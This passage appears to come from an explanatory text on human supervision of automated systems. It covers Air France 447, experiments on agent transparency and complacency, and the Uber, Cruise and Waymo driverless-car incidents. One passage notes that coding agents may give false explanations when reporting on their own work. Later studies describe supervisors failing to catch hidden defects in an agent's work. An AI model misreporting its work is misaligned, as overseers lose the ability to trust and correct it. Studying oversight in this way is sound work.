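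Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as the controllers of the leaking hot-water tank did. This fits Flight 447 less well, because its autopilot disconnected within about a second of the airspeed readings failing. The argument about practice fits better. In the previous 30 days, the pilot flying had logged 61 hours but only one landing, and his colleague 39 hours and two landings. Most of a long flight is flown on autopilot, so their totals of 2,936 and 6,547 hours are a poor measure of how well they could fly by hand at 35,000 feet. The BEA considered the lack of practical training at high altitude one reason for the abrupt first control inputs.

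### Mode confusion

A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode of a system but is wrong in the current one. Nadine Sarter and David Woods examined the problem in "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?", a chapter in the volume edited by Gilson and colleagues. Pilots are especially prone to mode errors when automation changes mode without their command, because they have no action of their own to remember.

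Endsley gives the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 880 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as the crew intended.

Two modes changed on Flight 447 without the pilots requesting it. The flight controls switched to alternate law, in which holding the stick back could cause a stall. The monitoring co-pilot announced this change, but the BEA thought that the pilot flying might still have believed that the aircraft could not stall. The flight director also changed from holding the cruising altitude to holding a rate of climb. Its bars looked the same, and neither pilot called out the new mode. If the pilot flying thought the bars would lead him back to his cruising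 level, following them would have seemed sensible.

### The out-of-the-loop experiment

Pilots had already complained about losing touch with automated aircraft. Adams and Pew (1990), in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, quoted one who said that in older cockpits "the workload was high but you were always aware of what's going on". New cockpits replaced hundreds of gauges with about six screens, but Adams and Pew argued that staying aware took mental work that competed with the pilot's other tasks.

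Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this loss of awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants performed a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make decisions. The researchers varied how much control participants kept, from making every decision themselves to watching the program decide. The expert system then failed, and the researchers measured how long participants took to decide without it.

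Participants who had lower situation awareness under automation also took longer to decide after the failure. Keeping more control reduced the loss of awareness. The loss affected what participants understood (level 2) more than what they had perceived (level 1), which suggests that they had seen the data but had not worked out its meaning. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. They inferred this from the pattern of results, and their navigation task involved none of the danger or physical skill of flying.

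The result also only partly matches Flight 447. The pilot took the controls within seconds, so his problem was how he understood the situation and what he did, not a slow decision. The experiment is more useful as a reason to keep people involved before a failure. Later work, such as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), explored intermediate levels of automation for this purpose, whereas the A330 crew went from monitoring an autopilot to flying by hand in a single step.

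### Was it the interface or the training?

The interface did little to help the crew identify the fault. No message stated that the speeds were unreliable. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and gave a maximum speed but no minimum. This may have made the pilot flying more likely to fear that the aircraft was going too fast, and at one point he reduced thrust to idle. His colleague also could not easily see his sidestick inputs.

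Unreliable airspeed had confused other crews too, so a different crew on Flight 447 would probably also have been confused. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases on A330 and A340 aircraft and found no sign that any crew had applied the written procedure, which includes switching off the flight director. In a larger set of crew statements, many pilots said they had thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation.

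But the earlier crews generally kept their altitude within about 1,000 feet, apart from some deliberate descents. The closest comparison is an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003. When its autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. They responded to the stall warnings by pushing the nose down hard, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The BEA's simulation of Flight 447 also indicated that if the pilot had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually but changed little in pitch or altitude.

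The interface therefore better explains the confusion, which many crews shared, while the pilots' handling of the aircraft explains why this flight crashed. Training contributed to both. All three pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator in roughly the previous year, but the co-pilots' exercise did not include the many failure messages they saw on the flight. The BEA noted that airspeed faults take too many forms for training to cover them all, which is a strong reason to have the aircraft identify the fault explicitly.

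*The ironies of human factors* (2025) questions the usual reliance on procedures, training and automation to control human variability, which it treats as an asset. The 13 earlier crews partly support this view, since they stayed safe without following the procedure. But the abrupt climb on Flight 447 was also a variation, and pilots need enough practice to tell a useful improvisation from a dangerous one.

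### Changes after the accident

Before the crash, Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, had studied cases of probe icing and decided not to require airlines to replace the probes, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Air France had begun replacing its probes only two days before the accident. In August 2009 EASA ordered airlines to stop using that probe model on the A330 and A340.

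The BEA made 41 safety recommendations. Flying magazine reported that they included better simulators, more realistic exercises, improved flight instruments, and a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds. In the United States, rules that took full effect in 2019 require airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls in a simulator, although the main reason for the rules was another 2009 crash, of a Colgan Air turboprop.

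The BEA had also asked European and American regulators in 2011 to consider requiring an angle-of-attack indicator that pilots could read directly. No general requirement followed in the next decade. On Flight 447, such an indicator would have shown the angle rising from 6 to more than 40 degrees while the pilot held the nose up, which is strong evidence for requiring one. But pilots would also need to see the stall limit, because it changes with speed and in cruise may be only 1.5 degrees above the aircraft's current angle. If the indicator had followed the same 60-knot rule as the warning, it would have gone blank at about 2:11:45, just after the captain returned.

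## Experiments on showing supervisors an automated system's reasoning

The flight director on Flight 447 showed the pilot where to steer but not why, so the pilot could not judge from its bars alone whether to follow them. People who supervise software that plans routes or recommends decisions face a similar problem. One proposed remedy is greater transparency, the extent to which a display reveals an automated system's goals, reasons, uncertainty and expected outcomes. Transparent displays differ in this from ecological displays, which show the constraints of a physical process.

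Researchers test transparency by showing people more or less of the same automated system's reasoning and measuring whether they accept its good recommendations and reject its bad ones. Showing the reasoning has helped in several experiments, but in others it made people worse at catching serious errors.

### A three-level model of transparency

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Chen, Procci and colleagues, mainly at the US Army Research Laboratory, adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness into a widely used guide to what such a display should contain. They used "agent" to mean any robot or program that pursues goals with some independence. The agents in the early experiments were not language models. At level 1, the display shows the agent's goals and actions. Level 2 adds its reasons, and level 3 adds its predictions and how uncertain they are.

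The table applies these levels to one mission, a search for a man at a military base. It draws on a screen from an experiment by Stowers and colleagues, which Bhaskara (2017) describes in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence research organisation.

| Level | What the supervisor learns | On the search screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent proposes | Plan A sends Hawk, a drone, and Panther, a ground vehicle |
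| 2 | Why it proposes this | Hawk is the fastest drone, Panther can avoid pedestrians, and both can search where visibility is poor |
| 3, predictions | What it expects to happen | Hawk will arrive first, and Panther will move quickly along the base road |
| 3, uncertainty | What could make it wrong | The length of the search is unknown, and the agent assumes it will be short |

Suppose Hawk can fly for 40 minutes and needs 10 minutes to reach the search area and 10 to return, which leaves 20 minutes for the search. The first three rows make Plan A look good. But if the supervisor has an intelligence report that the man is hiding, the last row is a reason to reject it, because the search could easily take longer than 20 minutes.

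In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues treat their own levels as separate kinds of information and suggest that a supervisor in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. Bhaskara pointed out that nobody had tested this suggestion.

Chen and colleagues thought a good transparency display should make people trust a system less if it is unreliable. They therefore wanted researchers to measure separately how often people accept correct recommendations and how often they reject incorrect ones. A supervisor who approves everything would score perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second.

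### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with college students, who directed unmanned vehicles in simulated military missions. For each mission the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. The students had to compare the plans' speed, coverage and vehicle capabilities with what the commander wanted. They received four intelligence messages beforehand, only two of which were relevant.

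The simplest display showed only the basic plan. A fuller one added the agent's reasons, in text and in a chart whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also marked what was uncertain, for example by making a wedge or vehicle icon see-through and adding a note that the effect of fog on speed was unknown.

Bhaskara reports the results for the two fuller displays and the improvement over the simplest one, so the first row here can be calculated from those figures.

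| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | About 76% | About 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The students' response times and workload ratings did not differ between the displays. Showing the system's reasons helped students both to accept good plans and to reject bad ones. Showing its uncertainty did little to help them accept good plans but helped them considerably to reject bad ones, probably because it directed them to something they could check against the messages.

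Even with the fullest display, the students accepted 19 percent of the bad recommendations. How much this matters depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose it recommends 1,000 plans, 50 of them bad. At the students' rates, supervisors with the fullest display would accept about 10 bad plans (compared with about 23 for the basic display), but they would also reject about 105 good ones. Someone who approved everything would accept all 50 bad plans but reject no good ones. Supervision would therefore be worthwhile only if accepting a bad plan did at least 2.6 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. In practice, people who knew that the agent was right 95 percent of the time would probably reject fewer of its plans.

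Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different screen that separated predictions from uncertainty. According to a review of research based on the model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), performance was again best with the fullest display and workload did not increase, but this time people took longer to decide when they had more to read.

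Selkowitz and colleagues measured awareness directly. Their participants followed a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers, and answered SAGAT-style questions when the simulation paused. They understood the robot's reasons better when the screen also showed its predictions than when it showed the reasons alone. The predictions may have made the reasons easier to grasp, since seeing that a detour will save fuel helps explain why the robot took it. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve understanding further. This information may have been more useful to Mercado's students because they had to decide whether to overrule an agent, while Selkowitz's participants had to understand the robot.

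The agent in Mercado's study sometimes recommended the wrong plan, but the supporting information on the screen was always accurate. The study therefore can't show how people would respond to a false explanation, which coding agents may give when they report on their own work.

### Complacency and the amount of reasoning

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examined how the amount of reasoning an agent shows affects complacency, which here means accepting the agent's recommendation when it is wrong. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated city with help from an agent called RoboLeader. They also had to watch for threats and answer messages from their commanders.

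When RoboLeader recommended a new route, its message took one of three forms. The shortest only announced the recommendation. The medium version added a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The longest also gave the age of the information, such as one hour.

In the first experiment, participants had information about their original route but not about the alternative. They accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations with the medium message than with the shortest one. With the longest message, complacency returned to about the level seen with no reasoning. The form of the message did not significantly affect response time or workload.

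The experiment is better evidence against ambiguous explanations than against long ones. The longest message was only a few words longer than the medium one, and the extra words were ambiguous. Fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened since, and participants could not tell how RoboLeader had taken the delay into account. According to the 2018 review, clearer information might have had a different effect.

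In the second experiment, participants received information about both routes. Seeing the system's reasoning helped little, and it seemed to harm the performance of people who had rated themselves as prone to complacency. Those who had rated themselves as less prone were largely unaffected. Participants could now compare the routes themselves, so they needed an explanation less, and some may have relied on it instead of making the comparison.

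### Apartment prices with visible workings

The most detailed evidence that transparency can do harm comes from a civilian task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a statistical model. One version of the model used only two features:

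predicted price = constant + $350,000 × number of bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet.

Another version used eight features, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants could see the number by which the model multiplied each feature, while others had a black box that gave only a prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight facts about each one. The researchers chose almost all the apartments so that both versions gave the same rounded prediction, which meant that only the presentation of the model varied.

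The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, participants moved on to twelve more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. The gap between their guess and the prediction measured how well they could anticipate the model, and the gap between the prediction and their own estimate measured how closely they followed it. For someone who guessed $1.0 million, saw a prediction of $1.2 million, and then estimated $1.1 million, these gaps would be $200,000 and $100,000.

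The final apartment tested whether participants would notice a mistake by the model. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although they are of little use in a one-bedroom home. Participants who recognised the mistake should have estimated a much lower price.

People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were the best at anticipating its predictions. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed it no more closely than people followed an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the workings stayed significantly closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not (p = 0.003). On a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the workings made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's prediction.

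Having any model had mixed effects. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model made smaller errors than those without one, though they would have done better by copying its predictions. On the two-bathroom apartment, whose sale price the researchers knew, those with a model did worse than those without. The model's high prediction had probably pulled their estimates upwards, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

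A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, produced much the same results, so unfamiliarity with New York prices does not explain them.

### Testing the overload explanation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. People busy with the model's numbers might have overlooked the apartment's strange layout.

Participants may also have anchored on their own guesses of the model's prediction, which they made before estimating the price and which stayed on the screen. People who could see the model's workings guessed its prediction accurately, so the number on their screen was too high. People with a black box tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

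In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw the model, and could then revise their estimates. The harm from visible workings disappeared. This result fits both explanations, because participants had already looked at each apartment without distraction, and the number on their screen was now their own earlier estimate.

The fourth experiment separated the two explanations. The researchers stopped asking participants to guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. They used only the two-feature model and showed half of the 800 participants a red message whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who could see the model's workings again did worse on the unusual apartments, so the guesses could not have been the whole cause. With the message, everyone's estimates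 improved and seeing the workings no longer had a significant effect.

This supports the overload explanation but doesn't prove it. The two-feature model involved only a few numbers, which seems unlikely to overload anyone. Participants may instead have found the price more convincing because they could see a sensible-looking calculation behind it. A message about the odd layout would have helped under either explanation. The researchers measured participants' estimates and confidence, but not whether they had noticed the extra bathrooms.

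The message may also work less well outside the laboratory. In the experiment it appeared only for apartments that the model badly overpriced, but real-world software that flags unusual cases would have the same limits as alarm rules.

The researchers themselves benefited from the model's transparency. They designed the trap by reading its formula and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms, which would have been much harder with a black box. They had time to look for weaknesses in the formula, while their participants had to judge one apartment after another. Accident investigators and supervisors likewise use the same information under very different conditions.

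### How consistent the evidence is

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched systematically for controlled experiments in safety-critical fields. Their final sample contained 17, which is a small basis for general rules about displays. The military experiments already show how much the results can vary.

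| Experiment | Most successful display | Response time | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado: choosing plans | Reasons and uncertainty | No difference | No difference |
| Stowers: choosing plans | Reasons, predictions and uncertainty | Longer with more information | No increase |
| Selkowitz: following a robot | Reasons and predictions | Not reported | No difference |
| Wright: guiding a convoy, first experiment | Reasons without the age of the report | No difference | No difference |

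The workload results are the most consistent in the table, although they come from questionnaires. The 2018 review cites an exception, a study by Helldin and colleagues (2014) in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets but increased their workload and slowed their decisions.

Meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of several experiments, do not resolve the disagreement about performance. In some, greater transparency is associated with more accurate use of automation and no increase in time or workload. Another, covering ten studies, did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. The result may depend on which tasks the analysts include.

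The type of error is probably an important factor. Mercado's students could compare the agent's stated reasons with facts they had received separately. The apartment model's workings were also accurate, but it made a mistake because its formula left out the relation between bathrooms and bedrooms. A display of a system's reasoning shows what the system took into account, so the supervisor has to notice what is missing. An uncertainty note can help, but only if the software can identify the gap, and the apartment model could not detect that a layout was unusual.

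The choice of participants also matters. Mercado tested students, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested members of the public and warned that experts might respond differently. In the first DURESS experiment, the fuller display mainly helped the experts. Training could similarly affect how much people benefit from transparency, but comparing studies can't establish this because the tasks differ as well.

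Many experiments also make supervision easier than it is in practice. Mercado's students knew that every recommendation required a decision, while a real supervisor may have no reason to suspect a problem. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes a more realistic design. Participants oversaw Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on sites designed to manipulate users, without being told that the study was about manipulation.

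### Felt and measured understanding

People's impressions of a display can be a poor guide to how well it works. In Wright's first convoy experiment, participants wrongly accepted RoboLeader's suggestions least often with the medium message, yet they reported more trust in RoboLeader with the longest message and rated the medium one less usable than either of the others.

In the first apartment experiment too, stated confidence was a misleading guide to behavior. People who could see the two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in it than people with the hidden eight-feature model did in theirs, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely. The second experiment did not reproduce the difference in confidence.

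Recent experiments with language-model agents have found a similar gap. These agents can produce long records of their reasoning and actions, which supervisors often have to check after the work is done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operated a computer to answer questions. Participants using the existing display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, missed small errors that had important effects.

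The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Saving time is useful, but the extra confidence is a risk because it could lead people to check less even though they are no more likely to be right.

This result seems at odds with Mercado's finding that people rejected more bad plans when they could see what was uncertain. One possible reason is that the researchers in Mercado's study had decided in advance which plan was correct, while people checking the computer agent had their own ideas of a correct answer, which sometimes changed during the work. Stating the agent's assumptions does not help much if the supervisor is unsure what the answer should look like.

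*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw an agent's programming work. It distinguished how well they believed they were overseeing the agent, what they did to check it, and whether those checks were effective. Participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their success at finding defects varied substantially between tasks while their confidence stayed about the same, so they could not use their confidence to tell which tasks needed another look.

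For example, suppose an agent writes a program that adds up a shop's monthly sales but leaves out any order without a postcode. The supervisor tests it on ten complete orders and gets the right total. This gives the supervisor a reason to feel confident, but no number of complete orders would reveal the defect. A longer account of the agent's steps would help only if it led the supervisor to try an order without a postcode.

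## Driverless cars and their human supervisors, 2018 to 2026

The supervisor of a driverless car may have only a second or two to react. During road tests, the supervisor usually sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Commercial robotaxis often have nobody at the wheel, and remote staff help when the software encounters a situation it cannot resolve. Both arrangements have failed in cases where cameras and other sensors recorded the danger.

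### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the system's records. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the software classified the woman from radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light).

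| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
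| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on its classification. For a bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to travel along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it kept losing track of her movement.

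The software could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it treated the woman as stationary after most changes in her classification. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history of her positions to build up, the software had assigned her the wrong goal and predicted that she would move parallel to the car.

These errors left the car too little time to stop. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but it had to build up to that rate over 1.4 seconds. From 45 mph, the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop, including about 26 metres while the braking built up. It covered roughly that distance in the last 2.2 seconds before impact. By this rough calculation, which ignores any delay in the brakes, a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been just early enough for the car to stop, but the software detected the emergency only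 1.2 seconds before impact.

The software then delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. Uber had added the delay because the system sometimes detected hazards that did not exist and might have braked violently in response. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the audible alert came only at the end of the delay, 0.2 seconds before impact. Because full braking could no longer prevent the collision, the system was designed to slow the car gradually, even though full braking might have made the impact less severe. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's.

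### What reached the operator

A tablet on the centre console displayed a navigation screen, which the operator could tap to tag events for the engineers. Nothing on it required her input in the last 19 minutes of the trip, so she had no warning that the software was repeatedly reclassifying an object ahead.

The operator had a windscreen and a lit road in front of her. According to the NTSB's final report, a camera facing her showed her looking down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. Phone records indicate that she was streaming a television show. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the collision. This is a failure to look in Endsley's classification, and showing more information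 on the tablet would have helped little because she was looking at her phone.

The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency, a kind of label that Dekker and Hollnagel had criticised as an explanation. In this case, video and phone records show her inattention independently of the crash. They do not show why her attention lapsed, though long periods of uneventful monitoring are a known cause of the out-of-the-loop problem. Uber had also removed the second operator who used to ride in its test cars, and it rarely used the recordings available to it to check whether operators were following its procedures.

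An alert almost four seconds before impact, when the software began switching between classifications of the pedestrian, might have made the operator look up in time, unless it had sounded so often on ordinary drives that she ignored it. Uber's changes after the crash addressed the problem more directly. It restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, removed the one-second pause and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber's engineers wrote that software knowing about the crash, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle hazards they had not yet met.

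### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody inside to take over. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

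Cruise (2024) released a legal review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Both firms were working for Cruise. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law at Stanford University, pointed out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, drew more critical conclusions from the same material.

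The car's software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. It predicted paths for her and for the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked these paths only for conflicts with the car's own route. After the Nissan hit her, the software classified her only intermittently. It finally braked because it detected something occupying the space ahead.

The software located the impact using tracking data from just before contact. By then the pedestrian was so close that the lidar sensors detected only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact made the car try to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map led the software to reject the position.

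The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then set off, reaching 7.7 mph. A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. About two seconds after the car set off, a front wheel began to slip because her body resisted the motion. The software treated the resulting difference in wheel rotation as a fault in the car and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the first contact. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

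Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so each component apparently worked as designed. It also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the driverless car hit her would have prevented the collision. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the driverless car did, which left the software about two seconds to react. Exponent is more convincing about human drivers, who typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. It accepted that an attentive human driver would not have driven on after the impact without investigating.

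### What Cruise staff had on video

Contractors at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona had live video and sound within five seconds of the impact, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which combined the timelines from both reviews. Notes from Cruise's own interviews record that one contractor reported "ped flung onto hood of AV. You could see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car was already pulling over.

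Koopman infers that the contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. The notes only partly support this, since a person could see the car move and hear bumps without realising that the pedestrian was underneath. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either contractor. In any case, the car had started moving before they connected, and someone who connected after five seconds had less than four seconds before its final stop.

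The rest of the company took much longer to find out.

| Time | What staff had |
|---|---|
| Within seconds of the collision | The remote centre receives a three-second clip and data on the car's movement |
| Within minutes | Managers have a 14-second video that does not include the dragging |
| That night | A contractor at the scene sees blood and skin two to three car lengths from the car |
| 2:14 a.m. | A 45-second video from nine cameras becomes available, but nobody receives a notification |
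| By 2:23 a.m. | Photographs from the scene are in the company's incident database |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineering director tells colleagues that the car may have moved with the pedestrian underneath |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive the notification about the full video |

The director, Wood, worked this out from the movement data at the remote centre. The data existed within seconds of the collision, but Quinn Emanuel found nobody else at Cruise who had looked at them before Wood did, more than six hours later. The full video was ready more than four hours before anyone heard about it, because the system sent its notification only after uploading all the car's other data. Nobody at headquarters appears to have questioned the remote contractors until an internal review the following week.

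Managers were also concentrating on early news reports, which blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. The 14-second video proved those reports wrong, and one executive called it "an exonerating video". The video was accurate and answered the managers' question, so they had little reason to look for a longer one.

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees had been in meetings or received messages about the dragging. In briefings that day, Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video for officials, but they mostly did not mention the dragging because they assumed the video would show it. Poor internet connections interrupted several showings, and the dragging was visible in only one of the nine camera views. Prashanthi Raman, a vice president who helped show the video to the San Francisco mayor's office, said she had not noticed the dragging.

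Poor understanding cannot explain everything that followed. After senior managers had discussed the dragging, Cruise's press team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators, but it had not interviewed the regulators. The U.S. Attorney's Office later announced, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, that the company had agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety.

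Koopman argues that after hitting a pedestrian, the car should have needed permission from the remote centre before it moved. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging. A rule to wait for permission would have prevented it even though the car wrongly concluded that it had been in a side impact. However, waiting cars can block the road, and stationary robotaxis had already obstructed traffic and emergency crews in San Francisco. The rule also makes safety depend on whether the person giving permission can see enough and answer correctly.

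### A school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a remote agent gave the wrong answer to a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas. At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a school bus was picking up pupils on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence of events, drawing on video evidence.

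The empty Waymo car approached the school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus. The Waymo software sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane next to the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

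In Tempe and San Francisco, the software misjudged the situation and the supervisors could not or did not correct it in time. In Austin, the car had already correctly stopped, and it would presumably have stayed stopped longer if the agent had answered "Yes" or had not answered. Shepardson (2026) reports in the Reuters article *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question. But the NTSB gives only the order of events, so it is not clear what made the software uncertain.

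It is also unclear why the agent was wrong. In September 2026 the NTSB's page on the incident still carried its preliminary account of 3 March, which does not describe what the agent could see or how long they took to reply. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. If the agent had a poor or outdated picture, a better camera feed would help. If the agent misread a good picture, training or more time would help, and if the agent pressed the wrong button, a request for confirmation would.

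The wording of the question may have made an error harder to detect because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that the agent saw a different kind of bus, saw a school bus with its lights off, or could not make out any lights. Separate questions, with "cannot tell" as a possible answer, would have let the software treat these cases differently. Because an unjustified "No" can send a car past children crossing the road, while an unnecessary wait delays a few drivers, there is good reason to require more evidence for moving than for staying put, such as a second agent's agreement.

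Texas officials had already reported at least 19 cases that school year in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses, so this agent's mistake cannot explain the wider problem. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, and said a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. Five incidents in November had happened after an earlier update. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had solved the problem, and the company refused.

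Koopman notes that the reports came mainly from Austin because the school buses there carry cameras that catch cars passing illegally. He asks whether Waymo had failed to detect the violations in its own data or had detected them and not acted. The answer is not public. Either way, people outside the company revealed the problem using a separate record designed to detect this offence.

### The San Francisco blackout and the queue for help

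Even a remote agent who can see the scene clearly needs time to assess it. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco stopped groups of Waymo cars at intersections. Waymo later said the blackout had caused a spike in requests to its remote staff, and the requests overwhelmed the system, as Thubron reported in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, hundreds of cars stalled and some blocked emergency vehicles.

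Waymo has said that it has about 70 remote agents on duty at any one time. The other figures in this example are invented to show how a queue can form. If each request takes 30 seconds, one agent clears two a minute and 70 agents clear 140. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour. They send 50 requests a minute, which the agents can handle easily. If a blackout makes each car ask every 15 minutes instead, the cars send 200 requests a minute, and

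growth of the backlog = 200 − 140 = 60 requests a minute.

After 10 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than four minutes for an answer. After half an hour, the backlog is 1,800 and the wait is almost 13 minutes. Even if demand falls to 100 requests a minute after the first 10 minutes, the agents reduce the backlog by only 40 requests a minute and need another 15 minutes to clear it.

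The company could keep up with demand by employing 100 agents, but 30 of them would have little to do on most days. It could instead ask the existing 70 to answer faster. If they spent a third less time on each picture, they would answer a request every 20 seconds and clear 210 a minute, just above the demand. The queue would disappear from the company's statistics, but agents might give more careless answers.

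One agent can look after many cars if they need help at different times, but a blackout affects all of them at once. An average doesn't show this problem, just as it doesn't show alarm floods. As with alarms, grouping may be part of the remedy. If twenty cars request help with the same dead traffic light, software could combine their requests so that one agent examines the intersection for all of them. Each car would still need to check that its own path was clear.

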